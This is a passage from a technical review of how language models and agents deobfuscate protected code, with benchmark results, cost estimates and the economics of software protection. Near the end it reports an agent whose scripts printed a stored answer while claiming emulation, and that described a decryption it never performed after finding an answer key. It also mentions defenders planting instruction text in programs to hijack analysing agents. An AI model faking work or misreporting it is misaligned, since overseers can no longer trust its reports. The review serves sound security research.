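Some of the ratings are generous. Grok 2 recovered all four formulas from the flattened code but attached three of them to the wrong remainders. For substitution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned a pattern without the constant 0xBAAAD0BF, and Tkachenko and colleagues left open whether it was equivalent to the original. It is not equivalent, because for an input of 0 the original returns 0xBAAAD0BF × 2, which overflows to 1,968,546,174, while Claude's version returns −3 × 2 = −6.

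The people who gave the hints also knew the answer, which an analyst wouldn't. The security company Quarkslab had already published an analysis of this function, so some models may have been trained on it.

### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps. In *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks*, Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to find the dispatcher, follow its state variable from block to block, rebuild the graph and then remove branches that can never run. The inputs were 12 textbook C programs, such as merge sort and binary search, given as C source or compiler intermediate code. Recovering the programs from stripped binaries would be harder.

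The team measured structure by the number of edits needed to turn one control-flow graph into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / size of the larger graph,

where size is blocks plus edges. The original `magnitude` has size 6 and its flattened version 11. Turning one into the other takes seven edits, so the flattened version scores 1 − 7/11 ≈ 0.36 before any repair.

To compare behaviour, the team ran both programs and scored the similarity of their printed text with BLEU. This is better evidence than comparing source code, but BLEU gives partial credit, so a sorting program that puts two numbers in the wrong order can still score high. The table gives these scores for flattening combined with opaque predicates, first with the plain prompt and then with the step-by-step one. "Failed" means the recovered program did not compile or run.

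| Model | OLLVM | Tigress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.2% → 99.0% | 76.8% → 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 79.5% → 92.3% | 61.4% → 90.4% |
| Qwen-3 Max | 81.3% → 91.4% | 53.6% → 87.3% |
| QwQ-32B | failed → 84.6% | failed → 79.1% |
| o3 | failed → failed | failed → 69.0% |

Averaged over all settings, GPT-5 gained about 16 percentage points in structure and 20.5 in output. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from examples in the prompt, which showed common opaque predicates and explained why their results never change. The test programs are also among the most widely published in computing. The team removed the names, but a model that recognizes merge sort could reproduce it from its training data.

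A second experiment inserted up to 40 opaque branches. On the three most complex programs, GPT-5's output score held steady up to 20 branches and fell below 0.8 at 40. QwQ-32B failed on the same programs with more than 10 branches.

The errors ranged from missing header lines, which the compiler reports at once, through malformed data structures to changes in what the program computes.

### Scripts

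JavaScript and PowerShell programs reach the analyst as source code. Text such as web addresses usually survives, in encoded form, and there are no disassembly errors. A common JavaScript obfuscator, Obfuscator.IO, moves all text into a table and replaces each use with a lookup:

```js
console.log('Hello World!');              // before
console[getString(438)](getString(442));  // after
```

*JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 1,298 programs obfuscated with seven transformations, and ran every result on test cases. GPT-4o's output was correct in 93% of cases and Codestral's in 84%. The other four models ranged from 30% to 64%. Two rule-based tools, JS-deobfuscator and Synchrony, each reached 84%.

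A tool that changes nothing passes execution tests, which is the opposite weakness to that of BinDeobfBench's semantic score. JS-deobfuscator reduced code complexity by 2%, compared with 22% for Synchrony and 38% for GPT-4o. A fair report should therefore include both execution test results and the reduction in complexity.

Almost all of the tools' failures came from one transformation, "self-defending" code, which stops working if it is reformatted. Only 2 of 1,298 such programs still worked after the tools processed them, compared with about 98% of the rest. This probably also explains much of the tools' sharp decline on combinations, since a combination of *k* of the seven transformations has a *k*/7 chance of including this one. GPT-4o's score also fell, to 20% with six transformations.

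Chen and colleagues tested obfuscated malware by comparing its recorded behaviour before and after deobfuscation. The language models averaged 15%, while the tools scored 84% to 86%. GPT-4o scored 8%, largely because it refused many of the requests.

Google's CASCADE (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these errors by never letting the model write code. Gemini only identifies the three functions that build, shuffle and read the text table. A separate check confirms that these functions depend on each other in the expected way. The system then runs them in a sandbox, and compiler passes replace each lookup with its result.

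CASCADE uses Gemini to help recover text hidden by this one obfuscator, but it leaves control-flow flattening in place. Rule-based detection can fail after a trivial edit, such as replacing `true` with `!false`. Gemini returned an answer for 99.28% of 11,740 test files, and 99.56% of those answers were right. CASCADE recovered an average of 945 pieces of text per file in 2.3 seconds. Its reported success rate of 98.93% measures only whether the program finished within a minute without crashing.

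*Assessing LLMs in Malicious Code Deobfuscation of Real-world Malware Campaigns* (Patsakis, Casino and Lykousas, 2024) tested four models on obfuscated PowerShell scripts from real attacks. The models had to extract the addresses from which the scripts download further malware. The paper reports an accuracy of 69.56% for full addresses and 88.78% for their domains. The domain is often enough to block an attack, so the lower figure understates the models' practical value. The models also sometimes refused or gave false output. An invented domain can lead a defender to block a harmless site, so testers should count invented addresses separately from missed ones.

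### Letting a model run tools

In most of these tests, a model had to do exact arithmetic over hundreds of lines without running anything. An agent could instead call D810 to unflatten a function, check a suspicious branch with a solver, run the result and try again after a failure. Agent4Decompile's lead on ordinary decompilation (section 11) suggests that such feedback would help, as does a study by Feng and Saha, which Mohseni's team summarizes. In that study, more of the models' output compiled and behaved correctly when they were trained to use the results of symbolic execution. The CASCADE team plans an agent that chooses among its compiler passes.

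The newest models scored in these comparisons, such as GPT-5 and Qwen-3 Max, date from 2025. Models from late 2026 are much stronger, so they probably fail less often than the rates above. Anyone planning to rely on a current model should repeat the tests with it, with and without tools.

### Spotting a plausible but wrong simplification

Wrong output often looks better than correct output, because a model tends to produce code that was common in its training data. Jiang's team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to simplify a program that prints "world hello". The model identified the text correctly in its reasoning, but its answer was "hello world". Restored names can mislead in the same way. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, points out that a restored name may come from the model's training or from text in the program, so it is weak evidence of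 what the code does.

A reader can find some errors in a model's output by comparing it with the binary. A constant that appears only in the output is suspicious, and so is a loop when the binary has no reachable backward jump. A missing constant is harder to judge, because instruction substitution adds random constants that correct deobfuscation should remove.

Other errors only appear when the code runs. Mohseni and colleagues show a recovered function that should compute the height of a tree:

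```c
return 1 + max(height(t->left), height(t->right));  /* original  */
return 1 + height(t->left) + height(t->right);      /* recovered */
```

The recovered version compiles and is just as short, but it counts the tree's nodes instead of computing its height. The two results are the same when every node has at most one child, so a test that used only such trees would pass. They differ for a root with two children, where the height is 2 and the count is 3.

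Test inputs should therefore reach every branch of both versions and include values for which two branches would give different results. Running the model several times is an easy additional check. If two of its simplified versions give different results for the same input, at least one is wrong, and the analyst can add that input to the test set. If the original can't be run even in an emulator, the analyst should keep the obfuscated code next to the simplified version and treat the simplification as a hypothesis.

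## Judging how much protection obfuscation still gives

With enough time and skill, an analyst can work out what most protected programs do, because each program contains everything needed to run it (section 7). Obfuscation makes that work slower and more expensive. Its value depends on how much time and money it adds to a particular job, such as recovering a licence key, and on what the answer is worth to the person who wants it. Mohseni and colleagues, whose step-by-step prompts are described in section 12, note that researchers often measure the added work by the running time of an automated attack, most of which is spent in the solver. Attackers who use language models also pay model fees and spend hours checking the output.

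### Why theory does not settle the question

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible for some programs. By "perfect" they meant that the obfuscated code reveals nothing beyond what anyone could learn by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. A simplified version of their counterexample uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*:

- Program C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
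- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*.

C looks like a program that always returns 0 to someone who can only query it, because they will almost certainly never guess *a*. But someone who has C's obfuscated code can give it to D, which returns 1. This works however well the obfuscator disguised C, because D only needs to run the code. The proof doesn't establish how long an analyst would need to break a licence check protected with VMProtect.

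Indistinguishability obfuscation has a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers consider sound. But the guarantee may not cover what an owner wants to hide. For the function `price` from section 7, it would hide whether the programmer wrote `x * 3` or `x + x + x`, but anyone could still run the function on 0 and 1, get 20 and 23, and guess the formula. Known constructions are also far too slow for ordinary software. Commercial tools do not use them, so the protection those tools give has to be measured.

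### Measured time and cost

The best data on human analysts come from unprotected code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 experts and 24 novices to analyse two programs of about 450 lines each, one with help from a language model and one without. With a model from 2024, novices' understanding score per unit of time rose by about 98%, to the experts' level, while the experts' hardly changed.

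In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to agents that operated the disassembler themselves. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best humans. The agents took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for those humans.

Studies that time people analyzing obfuscated code are harder to find. *ReSMT* (2025) presents a solver-based tool that recovered five obfuscated versions of a small program, but it compares the tool with estimated times for manual analysis.

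Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) reports how much it costs to use an agent against obfuscated code. The team obfuscated a small password checker with Tigress and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password. The agent could write scripts but could not run the password checker.

| Protection | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | solved | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | solved | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
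| Flattening | solved | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Flattening and arithmetic | solved | $1.47 | 8 minutes |
| The same, at the strongest settings | solved | $6.60 | 35 minutes |
| Virtualization | solved | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Two layers of virtualization | failed | over $6 | stopped |

Claude solved 8 of the 20 versions that the team could evaluate, and none of the seven heaviest combinations. A supervising model stopped most of the failed runs, so their costs are a lower bound on the cost of breaking the protection. Small differences in cost mean little, since the unprotected version cost $0.36 when the team ran it again.

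Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested larger programs. Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 19 unpublished programs averaging about 17,000 lines and 44 protection mechanisms that the team wrote. Each build has six tasks, and protection reduced the average number GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra, running without safety restrictions or a spending limit, kept most of its score, but each point cost 1.5 times as much. For weaker models, each point cost up to 35.3 times as much. Protection that adds little expense for an attacker with a strong model can therefore be prohibitively expensive for one with a weaker model.

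The public results page for Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) lists the cost of individual runs. On an unprotected network program written in C, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for $28.38, or $4.73 per task. On eight protected builds of that program, it completed 23 of 48 tasks for $396.95, or $17.26 per completed task. It completed all six tasks on one protected build for $19.92, but none on another for $93.81. With one run per build, some of that spread may be chance, but a program's owner can't assume that every protection adds the same cost to an attack.

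### The case that protection is eroding

Nicolò Altamura and Tim Blazytko, who both work in software protection, argued in June 2026 that obfuscation is becoming less effective. In their Recon conference talk, *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, they said that agents can now coordinate the whole deobfuscation process. The agents query a disassembler, write a script, patch the program, run the analysis again and apply what they learn to other functions or other samples of a malware family. Altamura and Blazytko did not claim that models understand obfuscated code perfectly.

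Reusing a script spreads its development cost over more samples. If a script costs $500 to develop and $0.10 to run on each sample, the total cost over 1,000 samples is $0.60 per sample.

Making code unreadable gives little protection if an attacker wants only its output, because an agent may not need to remove the obfuscation. In *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, the security company Quarkslab asked Claude to recover text hidden in ARM programs. The agent took about 45 minutes on average. It located the routine that decoded the text, copied it into a script or an emulator and ran it. Quarkslab never saw the agent defeat a protection directly.

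*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara et al., 2026) tested three agents on 24 puzzles from hacking competitions, most of them with some protection. The agents solved between 14 and 19 puzzles, depending on the agent and its tools. Removing the decompiler changed the outcome for only four puzzles, and for three of those it helped the agents. Tricks that break decompilers may therefore protect less against agents than against people.

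### The case that protection still works

Several people who hold this view sell protection. Every model failed on combined transformations in March 2025, and Tkachenko and colleagues, who work for Promon, took this as an upper limit on what models could do. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench suggest that models have since exceeded that limit. *The Mythos Era* (Bear, 2026) reports a test by Bear's employer, Thales, in which Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens on a protected application as on a successful analysis of the unprotected one, then recommended stopping without having found a vulnerability. This is a vendor's test of one application, and another attempt might find a vulnerability.

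Evidence from non-vendors supports a narrower claim. The 2026 review *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* describes agents as likely to fail on obfuscated programs and reports that many studies exclude such programs. In Elastic's tests, Claude recovered the outer interpreter of a program with two layers of virtualization, but used most of its budget doing so. It also failed on code that the program generates while running.

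Misdirection also works. In one of Nishizaka's puzzles, several agents analysed a decoy function that never runs and returned its false solution. In another, familiar-looking constants led them to the wrong cipher. The agents often kept to a mistaken plan even after repeated setbacks.

Elastic's team had Claude write three defences against language models during a one-week project, testing each version against a fresh agent and fixing whatever gave it away. One wrapped the password checker in 100,000 layers of encryption, which a computer removes in about 55 milliseconds. An agent that could not run the program spent 56 minutes and $9.67 without finishing. Elastic expects this protection to fade as agents gain tools for running code. Another hid the checker inside an ordinary encryption library. It defeated Claude, but the team doubts it would delay a skilled human for five minutes.

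Some defenders instead plant text in a program, hoping a model will obey it as an instruction. Elastic's attempts at this all failed against Claude Opus 4.6. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure) studies the technique against agents that use tools such as Ghidra. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) notes that research on obfuscation designed against models still lacks a broad comparison across models and programming languages.

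### A break-even example

All the figures here are hypothetical. An analyst would need 40 hours at $100 an hour to understand a protected function, so the manual cost *H* is $4,000. A model run costs *M* = $60, and checking its answer takes four hours, so *V* = $400. The model is right with probability *p*. If the check shows that it is wrong, the analyst does the whole job by hand. The expected cost of trying the model first is

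*M* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The expected cost is below *H* when *p* is greater than (*M* + *V*)/*H* = 460/4,000 = 11.5%. At *p* = 0.5, it is $2,460.

Now suppose stronger protection triples the manual cost to $12,000 and the model cost to $180, doubles the checking cost to $800, and lowers *p* to 0.2. Trying the model first then costs $180 + $800 + 0.8 × $12,000 = $10,580. This is 4.3 times the earlier cost of trying the model first, a larger increase than the tripling of the manual cost, because the model saves the analyst's time less often.

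Undetected errors can reverse the original result. Suppose the check misses 10% of wrong answers, and acting on one costs $50,000. At *p* = 0.5, the expected cost becomes

$460 + 0.5 × (0.9 × $4,000 + 0.1 × $50,000) = $4,760,

which is more than the manual cost. Quarkslab's experiments show why such errors are hard to catch. Some of Claude's scripts claimed to emulate the program but simply printed a stored answer. In one session, the agent found the answer key in its workspace and described a decryption that it had never performed. Its reports were equally confident whether or not the work had happened.

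### Software owners need years

An attacker who can check an answer for free, for instance by typing a recovered password into the program, can repeat the attempt until one works. If each attempt costs $60 and independently has a 5% chance of success, the expected cost of breaking the program is $60/0.05 = $1,200. The attacker can also keep a copy of the program and try again when a better model appears, and a single success may be enough to publish a crack for everyone.

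GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% on SRE-Bench, counting the best of four attempts. Few attackers have unrestricted access to such a model today, but an owner who needs protection for five years has to plan for attackers who will have it. Obfuscation remains useful for secrets that soon lose their value, such as the details of a release that the next update will replace. Altamura and Blazytko suggest varying the protection and intertwining its layers, which makes scripts harder to reuse.

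A secret that must stay safe for a long time should be kept out of the program. In another Quarkslab experiment, Claude tried to forge a request from an Android app to a server, but the request depended on a secret that only the server had. Claude succeeded only because the test server was running on the same computer, where Claude could read the secret directly.

### Malware authors may need only hours

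A malware campaign can succeed before anyone finishes analysing it. Defenders also have to process far more programs than an attacker who targets one product. Spence and colleagues cite a figure of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Analysing each with an agent would cost about $315,000 a day at Elastic's price for the unprotected password checker, and $4.8 million at the price for hardened flattening and arithmetic. Defenders would not analyse every near-copy this way, but a few dollars per sample matters much more to them than to someone attacking a single valuable program.

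SRE-Bench includes four synthetic malware programs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.5 of six tasks on the 32 protected builds of these programs and scored zero on 27 of them. It averaged 4.0 on the four unprotected builds with the same compiler settings. The model's safety restrictions may account for some of the failures. The tasks also required undoing the malware's effects, which is harder than recognizing that a program is malicious.

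Models can also produce new variants. In *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?*, Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) introduced MetamorphASM, a benchmark in which models disguise short pieces of assembly, typically twenty instructions long. They compared the text statistics of the original and rewritten code and had experts review samples, because they considered functional tests infeasible at that scale. The results show that models from 2024 could make code look different, but not that a whole malware program would still work after rewriting. Broken copies are less of a problem for malware authors, who can tolerate some, than for software vendors, who can't ship them.

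Defenders can sometimes block a rewritten program without understanding its code, because it may still contact the same address or damage files in the same way. But they should not treat protection itself as a sign of malice. Quarkslab's harmless test program checked whether someone was debugging or emulating it, and Claude repeatedly described it as spyware or a backdoor, sometimes with invented evidence. Tests of such agents should include protected but harmless programs, as should tests of the classifiers in section 7.
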